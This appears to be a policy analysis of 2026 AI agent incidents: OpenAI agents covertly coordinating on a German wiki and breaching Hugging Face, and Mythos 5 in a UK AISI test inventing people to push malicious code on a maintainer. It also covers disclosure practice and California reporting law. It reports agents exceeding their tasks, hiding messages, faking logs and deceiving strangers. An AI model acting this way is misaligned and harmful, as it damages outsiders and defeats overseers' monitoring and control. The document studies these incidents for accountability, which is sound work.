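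The researchers infer that OpenAI employees found the messages in June and shut the agents down. This is a reasonable reading of the logs, but it doesn't establish when the company's leaders knew. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode "weeks ago", which could mean almost any time that summer. When the story broke on 4 September, a spokesperson said the company could not respond to a report it had not seen, and denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

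OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, its statement did not say what the company had known or when. OpenAI wrote that "we considered the wiki incident to be an instance of misalignment", and the past tense suggests that someone had made that judgement before the story came out. Gizmodo read the statement the same way in *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* and asked OpenAI to confirm this, but got no reply before publication.

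OpenAI does not seem to have contacted the people who ran the wiki. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters on 9 September that he had not heard from the company. The European Commission had by then received a report from OpenAI about the case, but would not say when.

| | Hugging Face breach | Wiki case |
|---|---|---|
| Event begins | 11 July | 24 May |
| Victim notices | About 13–15 July | 2 June |
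| OpenAI notices | 19 July, after earlier warning signs | Probably by 21 June |
| OpenAI's label | Security incident | Misalignment |
| OpenAI notifies the victim | 20 July | Not by 9 September, according to the wiki's host |
| Somebody else publishes | 16 July (the victim) | 4 September (outside researchers) |
| OpenAI publishes | 21 July | 5 September |
| Delay from the start of the event to OpenAI's publication | 10 days | 104 days |
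| Delay from OpenAI noticing to its publication | 2 days | 76 days, if it knew by 21 June |

### "Security incident" or "misalignment"

OpenAI explained the difference in a statement of 5 September, which Engadget reprinted in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It said it had followed a traditional security playbook in the Hugging Face case because misalignment had "led to security impact to us and third parties". It had handled other misalignment largely as a research question, to be written up in publications such as system cards, in which developers describe a model's tests and behaviour. OpenAI handled the wiki case this second way because it was similar to cases the company had already shared.

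Misalignment caused both events, so the statement does not really separate them by cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) had described what the agents did in the July breach as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". "Security incident" describes an effect, which OpenAI saw in only one of the two events. An event can carry both labels, as the Hugging Face breach does.

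Whether an event is labelled a security incident or a research finding matters mainly because each label has its own routine. A security team has a list of people to call and expects to call them soon. Researchers publish a finding once they understand it, often as a general remark about how a model behaves, and they don't usually have a victim to notify. A careful reader might learn from a system card that a model sometimes uses the internet in unintended ways, but that would not have helped a volunteer in June who was deleting pages by hand and didn't know where they came from.

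The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* calls OpenAI's distinction real, and argues that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not fit cleanly under either a security breach or serious harm. That seems right, but the distinction depends on how badly the incident affected an outsider, which is hard for a developer to judge without contacting them. Leitner said that DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up, which OpenAI is unlikely to have learned from its own logs.

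The researchers found that the agents had also tried to tamper with the website itself, beyond editing its pages. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that this amounted to attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputed. If Olejnik is right, the wiki case also involved security, and OpenAI's own reasoning would have supported using the faster routine.

OpenAI acknowledged in its statement that it needed standards for reporting misalignment incidents as well as general properties of its models. On 16 September it published a voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports attached.

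### Effect, intent or departure from the task

A reporting scheme could classify events like these by what happened to the victim, by what any person intended, or by how far the agent departed from its task.

Classifying an incident by its effect is easiest for the victim. Hugging Face could write a useful disclosure on 16 July without knowing who had attacked it, because it knew which data and credentials the intruder had reached. On this basis, the breach is a security incident whether an AI agent or a criminal carried it out. The wiki case is less serious by the same measure, and Satter and Seetharaman describe it as "closer to spam" than to hacking.

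Even so, classifying an incident by its effects takes judgement. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), an entry in its automated incident monitor, counts the wiki case as harm to property and disruption of a virtual community. A second entry for the same event, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), cites the AI system's malfunction as well as its use. One entry dates the event to 2024 and the other to 2023.

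The greater weakness of classifying incidents by their effect is that it can hide a warning. OpenAI agents that were supposed to work alone set up a shared message board on DseWiki, a public website. This is worrying because other OpenAI agents used a message board to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face, but the damage to DseWiki gives almost no indication of that risk.

Intent matters a great deal to prosecutors, and when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, there was no person to indict who had intended the attack. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, to imagine that a foreign state had done the same. He said people would probably call it "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" and that indictments or sanctions would eventually follow.

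But intent is a poor basis for sorting reports. On 16 July Hugging Face did not know whether the attacker was using a jailbroken commercial model or an openly available one, and anyone filling in a report that day would probably have classified the incident as misuse. Five days later the correct classification was malfunction, although the damage was the same. Intent is also a matter of degree. OpenAI wanted its models to hack something and had removed the safeguards that might have stopped them, so only the target was unintended. In the wiki case, the agents had research questions to answer and nobody had asked for an attack of any kind, yet a scheme based on intent would put both events in the same category.

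Classifying incidents by whether the agent departed from its task is the only approach that shows what the two cases have in common. Both are misalignment incidents, events in which a model acts against what its developer or user intended. The evidence for this can be quite direct, as when one agent's recorded reasoning about the attack on Hugging Face included the remark "This is arguably unauthorized." The US agencies' later concept of a "control incident" is similar, since it covers an agent that exceeds its operator's limits without being instructed to. The Hugging Face attack would clearly qualify. The wiki case would also qualify if thousands of posts on somebody else's site count as "significant actions", which they probably should.

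But a victim cannot apply this test, because only the developer has the instructions and the logs. Outsiders depend heavily on what companies disclose. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list that METR compiled, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, and warns that companies may have had much more severe incidents that they missed or did not report.

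A test based on departure from instructions also ignores severity, so an agent that leaves a harmless note in the wrong folder gets the same label as one that breaks into a company. It also misses harm caused by an agent that follows its instructions. Suppose a shop asks an agent to find out how much traffic its website can handle, and the agent sends so much that every other site on the same server goes down. The agent did what the shop asked, but the owners of the other sites still need to know what happened.

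| Basis | Hugging Face breach | Wiki case | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the victim | Security incident | Spam, with a disputed attempt at tampering | Worrying behaviour that does little damage |
| Human intent | Malfunction | Malfunction | The difference between a break-in and a wrong answer |
| Departure from the task | Misalignment incident | Misalignment incident | Severity, and harm from an agent that follows instructions |

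The most workable arrangement is probably to record the effect on the victim separately from the agent's departure from its task, and to use the two for different purposes. The effect should determine who to notify and how soon. The departure should determine whether to tell other developers and a regulator as well, even when the damage is slight. Intent can be recorded once someone has established it. Under this arrangement, OpenAI would have handled the Hugging Face breach much as it did from 20 July onwards. DseWiki's operator would have received an email in June, and someone outside OpenAI would have known before the attack on Hugging Face began that agents were coordinating on public websites.

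### Were these just ordinary security lapses?

One can fairly object that none of this needs a special category. On this view, OpenAI ran risky tests in a poorly isolated environment, ignored the alarms, and let a program do what a human intruder would have done with the same opportunity. This view has good support. Casar's letter describes "improper sandboxing" and flawed security practices, and points out that OpenAI let evaluations continue after both the June and the July alerts. Willison calls an assumption behind the restrictions in the wiki case "quite naïve". OpenAI's technical report says that the guardrails on the products it sells would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. After the breach, the company initially cut off all outside network access for such tests, which it could have done earlier.

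The objection is mostly right about how the breach became possible, but it does not explain everything. The agents used flaws that the software's makers did not know about, so routine patching would not have closed them. Even so, proper isolation and a quicker response to the alarms might well have stopped the agents.

Even if the cause of OpenAI's lapse was ordinary, the organizations it affected needed to know about it. California requires a company that loses its customers' data to tell them, even when the cause was an employee's bad password. The customers need to know because of what they have lost. Hugging Face was in the same position, as were the Australian government and, to a lesser degree, DseWiki's operator. CPO Magazine reported in late September that an OpenAI agent had broken into Australia's national health portal in June and that the government did not hear of it until September.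 The portal appears to have had a serious weakness of its own, which made it more urgent to tell the people who could fix it.

An ordinary cause, such as a badly isolated test environment, can strengthen the case for telling other developers, because they can quickly check for the same problem. A strange failure of one experimental model may teach them little. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own models had also got into outside organisations' systems, so other developers evidently had reason to check.

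The same applies inside a company. One OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet in May, and on-call staff had traced the June alert to agents passing messages. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand that the message board existed or why it mattered. They let the evaluations restart on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again a day later.

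## How the UK AI Security Institute disclosed its own incident

AISI responded to its first alarm much faster than OpenAI had. On 28 July 2026, staff began reading an agent's activity within minutes of the alarm, and a week later the institute published an account of the incident, which it filed as INC-2026-07-28-01. The incident was still awkward for AISI, which looks for dangerous behaviour in other organisations' models and had let such behaviour escape from one of its own tests.

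### From the alert to publication

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent must solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. It made 122 runs with seven models. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous use. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* notes that neither of the two models that caused the incident is on sale in that form.

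Between 25 and 28 July, some of the agents acted against people and organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluation team reviewed the agent's activity and found the proposed code change on GitHub, which hosts the project. UK AISI says it then declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines.

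AISI then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert readers, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. The review covered more than 212,000 messages, according to *AI Security Incident Case*, an analysis by the security company NSFOCUS.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
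| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

AISI explains that most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents. The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about a fifth of its runs, but that rate is a poor estimate of how often it would do so from a fresh start.

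Before publishing, AISI told GitHub what the agents had done. The two organisations removed what the agents had left on the platform and notified the users the agents had approached. AISI also contacted other affected parties. Its summary doesn't date these notices, so readers can tell only that GitHub was told within a week. Waiting six days instead of one could have mattered a lot to the maintainer, who was dealing with people who did not exist.

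AISI published a summary and a technical report on 4 August, ten days after the first unsanctioned action. OpenAI took the same time to disclose the Hugging Face breach, but AISI noticed its incident sooner, after three days, and spent longer preparing its account. No victim had forced AISI to disclose, and the extra days let it publish a count of all the runs instead of a first impression of one.

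### Security incident, sandbox and harm

AISI declared a security incident after finding one malicious code change, before it knew how many runs had gone wrong. Nobody had broken into its systems or tampered with the models, so this was a security incident only in the broad sense of the term. Declaring it early was still useful because it started the process of notifying outsiders, which OpenAI skipped in the wiki case.

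AISI firmly stated that no agent had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment that separates a test from everything else AISI runs. The agents used internet access that AISI had deliberately given them, and none tried to break out or attack AISI's own systems. Engineers elsewhere need to know this, because an escape would mean that a technical barrier had failed and that anyone with the same barrier should check it. But it does not reduce AISI's part in the incident, because there was almost no barrier between the agents and the public internet.

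"Unsanctioned" is a slightly awkward word for the same reason. AISI had not told the agents to stay off the wider internet or to leave real people alone. The US agencies' definition of a control incident refers to limits that an operator has set. It seems reasonable to include limits too obvious to need stating, though a strict reader could object that AISI had only assumed these.

In the technical report, AISI assessed each event for its potential to cause real-world harm, and separately gave a brief summary of what harm, if any, followed. According to that summary, the most serious attempts failed, and some other actions had a limited real-world effect "in contained circumstances". One of these was presumably the case in which a member of the public suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment built for dangerous files.

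Assessing potential harm makes sense here because the actual harm depended so heavily on what other people did. If that person had opened the code on an ordinary laptop, AISI might have had real damage to report, even though the agent's actions would have been the same. AISI accepts that several cases came close to causing harm and that human vigilance prevented it. A scheme that graded only actual harm would give both the malicious code and a stray public message a score of zero. However, estimates of potential harm are partly guesswork, and in this case AISI was assessing a test it had run itself.

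AISI's statements about actual harm became firmer over time. In August its summary said that its investigations had "not evidenced" any, and the technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), said that none had resulted "to the best of our knowledge". By 23 October AISI (2026) was writing that "no real-world harm was caused". The later wording may well be right, since nearly three months had passed without a known victim, but AISI would have done better to say what further checks had justified dropping the qualification.

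It also depends on what counts as harm, which AISI's summary does not define. The maintainer had to deal with a campaign of deception, and GitHub's staff had to clean up after it. The OECD's list of harms does not clearly include wasted hours, but *Incident 1633* in the AI Incident Database names open-source maintainers and GitHub users among those the agents allegedly harmed.

### The causes AISI named

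Only one of the contributing causes in AISI's summary is mainly about the model. The agent kept looking for a way to finish its task, and AISI regards the deception as a by-product of that search. The other causes were AISI's own choices and mistakes. Some task prompts contained an error that made the challenge look impossible within its intended limits. Internet access was open, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation live, so general security monitoring picked up the traffic only afterwards. AISI also had not instructed the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought that models with alignment training (training to act as their developers intend) would need that instruction.

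AISI does not blame the faulty prompts alone, because in some runs the agent acted against outsiders even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. The prompts could still explain some of the behavior, since an agent that sees no legitimate solution has a reason to look for an illegitimate one.

AISI's most useful admission is about internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and writes that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". AISI describes its settings as common practice, so other evaluators had made the same judgement. AISI also had a fairly recent reason to reconsider. Its blog's list of posts shows that on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating in a test is very different from deceiving a stranger, but it was evidence that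 models would depart from the intended method when that helped them finish. The incident summary does not mention this finding.

### The October follow-up

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the changes it promised in August. It had tightened control of internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of evaluations, and reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. Most testing could resume that week, about nine weeks after the alert. AISI described these changes as the first phase of the work and set out what remained.

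This account of the repairs came from AISI itself, though the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber security authority, had supported the work. Some research on the problem continued during the pause. On 28 September AISI published an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, where the malicious code could not reach real people.

A longer report followed on 23 October. In August, AISI could not say whether the agent thought its targets were real people or characters in the exercise. The answer affects what kind of event this was. If a badly designed test gave the agent good reason to think everyone in it was fictional, the fault would lie mostly with the test. But an agent that disregards evidence that people are real could be dangerous in ordinary use.

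In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the moment just before the agent submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the full record of a model's work with a summary, and the model continues from that. The AISI researchers added statements to the summary telling the model that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that it was using the real internet. With each edited summary, they let the model continue its task in a simulation and separately asked it whether continuing would harm anyone.

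Mythos 5's behaviour did not match its answers. With about four added statements, most of its answers described the attack as harmful to a real person and outside the task. With 16, it still continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers then added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 samples. Most of the other models they tested showed a similar but smaller gap between answers and behaviour.

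The researchers also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, the model often took the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid justification, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the target was not real. Random mistakes would probably have sometimes supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive is finishing the task, but they say this is difficult to analyse.

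A broader experiment tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges, each with a clearly stated target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. No other model did so in more than 8%. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of samples its reasoning included a correct statement that the results were fabricated.

Newer Anthropic models did far better, with rates of 1% or less, but were also more likely to recognise the exercise as an alignment test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. AISI's stated position is more cautious than that suggests, as Järviniemi and colleagues write that they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better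 alignment but do not rule it out.

These results come from simulations of security challenges, and the researchers warn that they may not carry over to other work. Much of the evidence is also the models' own written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove their behaviour. Even so, the experiments in the October report make it much harder to believe than it was in August, at least for Mythos 5, that the agent had made an understandable mistake in a confusing test.

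AISI had the task instructions, the logs and the models' full reasoning, which is more than Hugging Face or the wiki's operator had. With these, it could establish what the agent did and test several explanations without the developer. But it lacked details of how Anthropic had trained Mythos 5, so its account of why the model reasons this way remains a hypothesis.

### An evaluator judging its own case

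Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, gives the same count of nine Mythos 5 runs out of 43. It also notes that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests then but no longer is. Each organisation would look better if the other were mainly to blame, whether Anthropic for its model or AISI for its test.

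Neither AISI nor Anthropic clearly gave in to this. AISI's October report focuses on the model but says near the start that evaluators must build environments in which a model cannot do harm even if it tries. Anthropic calls the behaviour concerning and accepts that it affected real people and organisations.

However, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had investigated separately, because they shared and discussed findings throughout. They had arranged for a few researchers on each side to read the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without sensitive information. Other investigators could use the same arrangement, since transcripts of an attack on real people are likely to contain details about those people.

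AISI said in August that it intended METR, the nonprofit that examined OpenAI's agents, to carry out an independent review, and that the two were still settling its scope. By 23 October, AISI was giving METR the transcripts and access it needed. The review could be especially valuable on the questions where AISI has most at stake, such as whether it should have blocked internet access earlier and whether its finding of no harm is correct. METR can answer those questions only if the scope covers AISI's decisions as well as the model's behaviour.

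Outside reactions differed partly on whose incident this was. Willison wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" while running a test with the safety filters off. Reuters said in a headline, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that "OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents" were implicated in new breaches. Each account leaves out half of what AISI reported, which was that the developers had made models that would deceive strangers to finish a task and that AISI had connected those models to the internet without adequate supervision.

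*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) praises the institute more generally. It calls AISI "highly effective", argues that headlines about AI agents hacking governments make its creation look increasingly shrewd, and credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. That record is a good reason for AISI to keep testing models, but it is little evidence of how well AISI supervised this test.

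AISI's account is weakest where it presents the incident as a success. It writes that this is "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" and that it surfaced in a controlled evaluation. But the evaluation was meant to compare two cyber ranges, and it lacked control. An alarm about network traffic led to the discovery after three days, and a stranger's caution had kept the code out of the project.

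The disclosure was still good by the standards of that summer. AISI gave the number of runs as well as the number of failures, which showed that most runs had gone as intended. It named its own mistakes in the first publication and published two follow-ups. Self-reporting worked here because AISI noticed the event and chose to be candid. An evaluator that failed to do either would have left no public record to compare with AISI's. AISI has said that it is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. Publishing the results would be a stricter test of its candour than disclosing an incident that GitHub and its users already knew about.

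### AISI's access to models and British law

AISI could run the test because Anthropic and OpenAI let it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute "has no legal power to compel companies to share models", and changing that would take legislation. They describe how fragile the arrangement became in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. A foreign government's request had interrupted AISI's work even though the companies had no dispute with the institute.

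Voluntary access has advantages. A law that only required incident reports would not give AISI access to models with their filters off. A company that saw AISI as an enforcement agency might let its lawyers decide what the testers could see. AISI seems keen to avoid this. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and hopes to develop practices with industry that could later inform formal standards.

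Much of what the public learns from this arrangement comes from AISI's own publications. In an early profile, the magazine Raconteur counted only two detailed evaluations, although AISI had by then tested 22 models without naming them. AISI has since disclosed more, and during 2026 it published assessments of named models including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and Kimi K3, which it tested jointly with CAISI. The GPT-6 Astra evaluation was unflattering to OpenAI, even though AISI depends on the company's goodwill.

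These publications describe what a model can do, or tends to do, in tests, not what has gone wrong at the companies. Of the posts on AISI's blog up to late October, only one is titled as an incident report, and it concerns AISI's own test. If a developer privately told the institute about a serious event, the public might not hear of it.

No British statute requires reports to AISI, so only more general laws can apply to such an event. For instance, a company that loses personal data must normally tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours, whoever or whatever caused the loss. An agent that spent a week deceiving a software maintainer without taking any personal data would not trigger that duty.

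In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come first. According to AISI's summary of his speech on 22 September, he committed the government to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with "appropriate transparency". On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement that would cover the disclosure of risks and incidents, along with human oversight and independent checks.

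An international agreement is attractive to Britain because the leading developers are mostly American and an incident in one country can easily harm people in another. But an agreement among governments does not by itself oblige a company to report anything. Each country would still have to pass a law or persuade developers to cooperate, and it would have to decide who receives the reports. If Britain waits for the principles before drafting a bill, AISI will probably keep relying on goodwill for some time.

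In the meantime, better technology for identifying AI agents and tracing their actions could help. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest this as one of several possible research priorities for AISI. Such a tool could have helped Hugging Face in July, because a victim who can identify the operator does not have to wait for the operator to come forward.

A future bill would also have to specify who must report incidents. If Parliament placed the duty only on frontier developers, as California does, Anthropic might have to report what Mythos 5 did, but the institute, which ran the test, held the logs and saw the alarm, would not have to.

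## Reporting duties in the United States

State law, not federal law, requires frontier developers in the United States to report some incidents. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The Hugging Face breach in July was the first prominent test of the California law. State officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it.

### What SB 53 makes reportable

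The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its reporting duty to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for an unreported incident, but only from large frontier developers, a category that depends on revenue. A start-up with little revenue that trained a frontier model would have to report incidents but would face no civil penalty under the act for failing to do so.

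Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which the act defines through four categories.

| Category | What happens | Harm it must cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or altered weights | Somebody without authority accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | A "catastrophic risk" materialises | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
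| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model, which the act does not define further | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the manner of the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

A risk counts as catastrophic only if the model is also doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; engaging in a cyberattack, or in conduct such as theft or extortion, with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The act excludes lawful activity of the federal government and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

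Only the deception category has an exclusion for testing. It leaves out deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", which makes sense because developers often test whether their models will deceive them. The category also covers only deception of the developer. During AISI's test, an agent invented people to pressure a software maintainer, but that deception would not qualify because the maintainer was a stranger.

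Under these harm conditions, if a foreign intelligence service secretly copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to tell California until somebody got hurt. The act's whistleblower provisions define "critical safety incident" more broadly, to include a theft of weights that causes loss of property. A theft that caused only loss of property could therefore count as a critical safety incident when deciding which employees are protected, but not when deciding whether the developer must report it.

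According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), late amendments to the bill, meant to address opponents' concerns, narrowed some of the incident categories to events that actually cause harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

### Deadlines and confidentiality

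A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, California's emergency agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The shorter deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so it gives less warning than one might expect. Theft of model weights or loss of control qualifies only if someone has been injured or killed, so neither deadline starts before then. A warning could come before anyone is hurt if a model had deceived its developer, or if a catastrophe had so far destroyed only property.

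Under the act, a report need only include the date of the incident, a "short and plain statement" of it, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Cal OES could presumably ask for more, such as the cause or the names of the people affected. A developer may amend its report as it learns more. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

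Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Such a summary might have alerted the state to the dangers of OpenAI's tests, but it covers the risks a developer foresees rather than incidents that have occurred.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law because the Legislature judged that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES and the attorney general may share a report with the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government after strongly considering risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also give the Legislature and the governor a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents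 it has reviewed. Because there are so few frontier developers, it may be hard to describe an incident usefully without revealing which developer was involved.

A reporting law needs some confidentiality, since a developer will write more guardedly if it expects its report to appear in a newspaper. But confidentiality leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the state has received no reports or has received several and acted on none. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences a report will have once Cal OES receives it.

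### The Hugging Face breach, category by category

Assuming that the OpenAI models involved were above the compute threshold, the breach still had to fit one of the four categories.

The reported losses were data, credentials and code, so the event was not a theft of weights. Even if the agents had also copied a frontier model's weights, the event would have fallen outside this category because no injuries were reported.

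The breach comes closer to the catastrophe category, since the agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, but the harm was too small to qualify. The known damage was far below $1 billion. A lawyer might argue that the act's phrase "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" includes a small harm from a danger that could have been enormous, but that reading stretches the meaning of "materialization".

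Loss of control most naturally describes what happened. The requirement of death or bodily injury by itself excludes this breach and would exclude almost any attack on a company that only stores data and code.

It is harder to judge whether the deception category applies. According to Mission Local, METR's investigation found that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That seems to count as deceiving the developer, and this category does not require anyone to have been hurt.

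The statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself, which is narrower than KQED's report that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and apparently not to find out whether the agents would falsify their logs, so the exclusion probably does not apply. OpenAI could argue, however, that a test with the safeguards switched off invites every kind of misbehaviour.

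The remaining condition is that the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The act does not give a baseline for the increase. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test and did limited damage. But the episode showed that hundreds of agents could coordinate an attack on an outside company while hiding some of their activity, which is fairly good evidence that a much worse attack is possible. There is a reasonable argument that OpenAI should have reported the breach under this category, but it might not succeed.

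Even if the alert of 27 June, which responders traced to the evaluation, had counted as a critical safety incident, OpenAI's report might not have provided an early warning. It would have been due on 12 July, the day after the agents began their attack on Hugging Face.

### What the state concluded

At a hearing of the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's homeland security division, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents.

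The spokesperson's general point is right, since an agency that watches for catastrophes does not need to hear about the theft of an OpenAI employee's laptop. But in this incident a developer's own models carried out a cyberattack against another company, which is one of the dangers the act lists. Snow also commented roughly two weeks before METR published its findings on the agents' logs. The word "threshold" fits the injury and damage conditions better than it fits the deception category, which depends on a judgement about what the behaviour revealed.

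The committee's chair, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was less sure than Snow. She told the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". In December, her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) page said it was still unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, had met the threshold. Given the wording on deception, her uncertainty seems more accurate than a flat no.

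Doubts about compliance go back to the law's first weeks. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was about the wording of OpenAI's own safety framework, not an unreported incident. Large developers must follow their frameworks once they have published them. OpenAI believes it complied. The state would not say whether it was investigating. After the Hugging Face breach, Attorney General Rob Bonta did announce an investigation.

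California therefore learned about the breach from public statements by Hugging Face and OpenAI. OpenAI did report it to the EU AI Office, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes.

### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the breach

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier and stronger bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Eight of California's members of Congress had written to Newsom opposing the bill, calling its concerns "hypothetical". Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill".

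The bill's text mostly supports him. The summary on LegiPlex describes a duty to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general. The final version defined such an incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm" in one of several ways, including a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Both describe what happened at OpenAI. An event could qualify even if nobody was hurt.

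OpenAI could still have argued that a raid for test answers did not demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm. The term covered very serious harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and a company that hosts AI models is not obviously critical infrastructure. SB 53's deception category leaves a similar uncertainty. But SB 1047 would have applied the test to any autonomous behaviour or failed control, whether or not the agents had also deceived OpenAI, so Wiener is probably right.

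SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. This deadline would have made little difference to the timing in July, because OpenAI published its involvement a day after it connected its agents to the breach. A report on the June alert might have mattered more, because it would have been due by 30 June, well before the attack. However, it's far from clear that anyone at OpenAI would have recognised the alert as an incident, since the on-call staff who saw it advised that the test did not have to stop.

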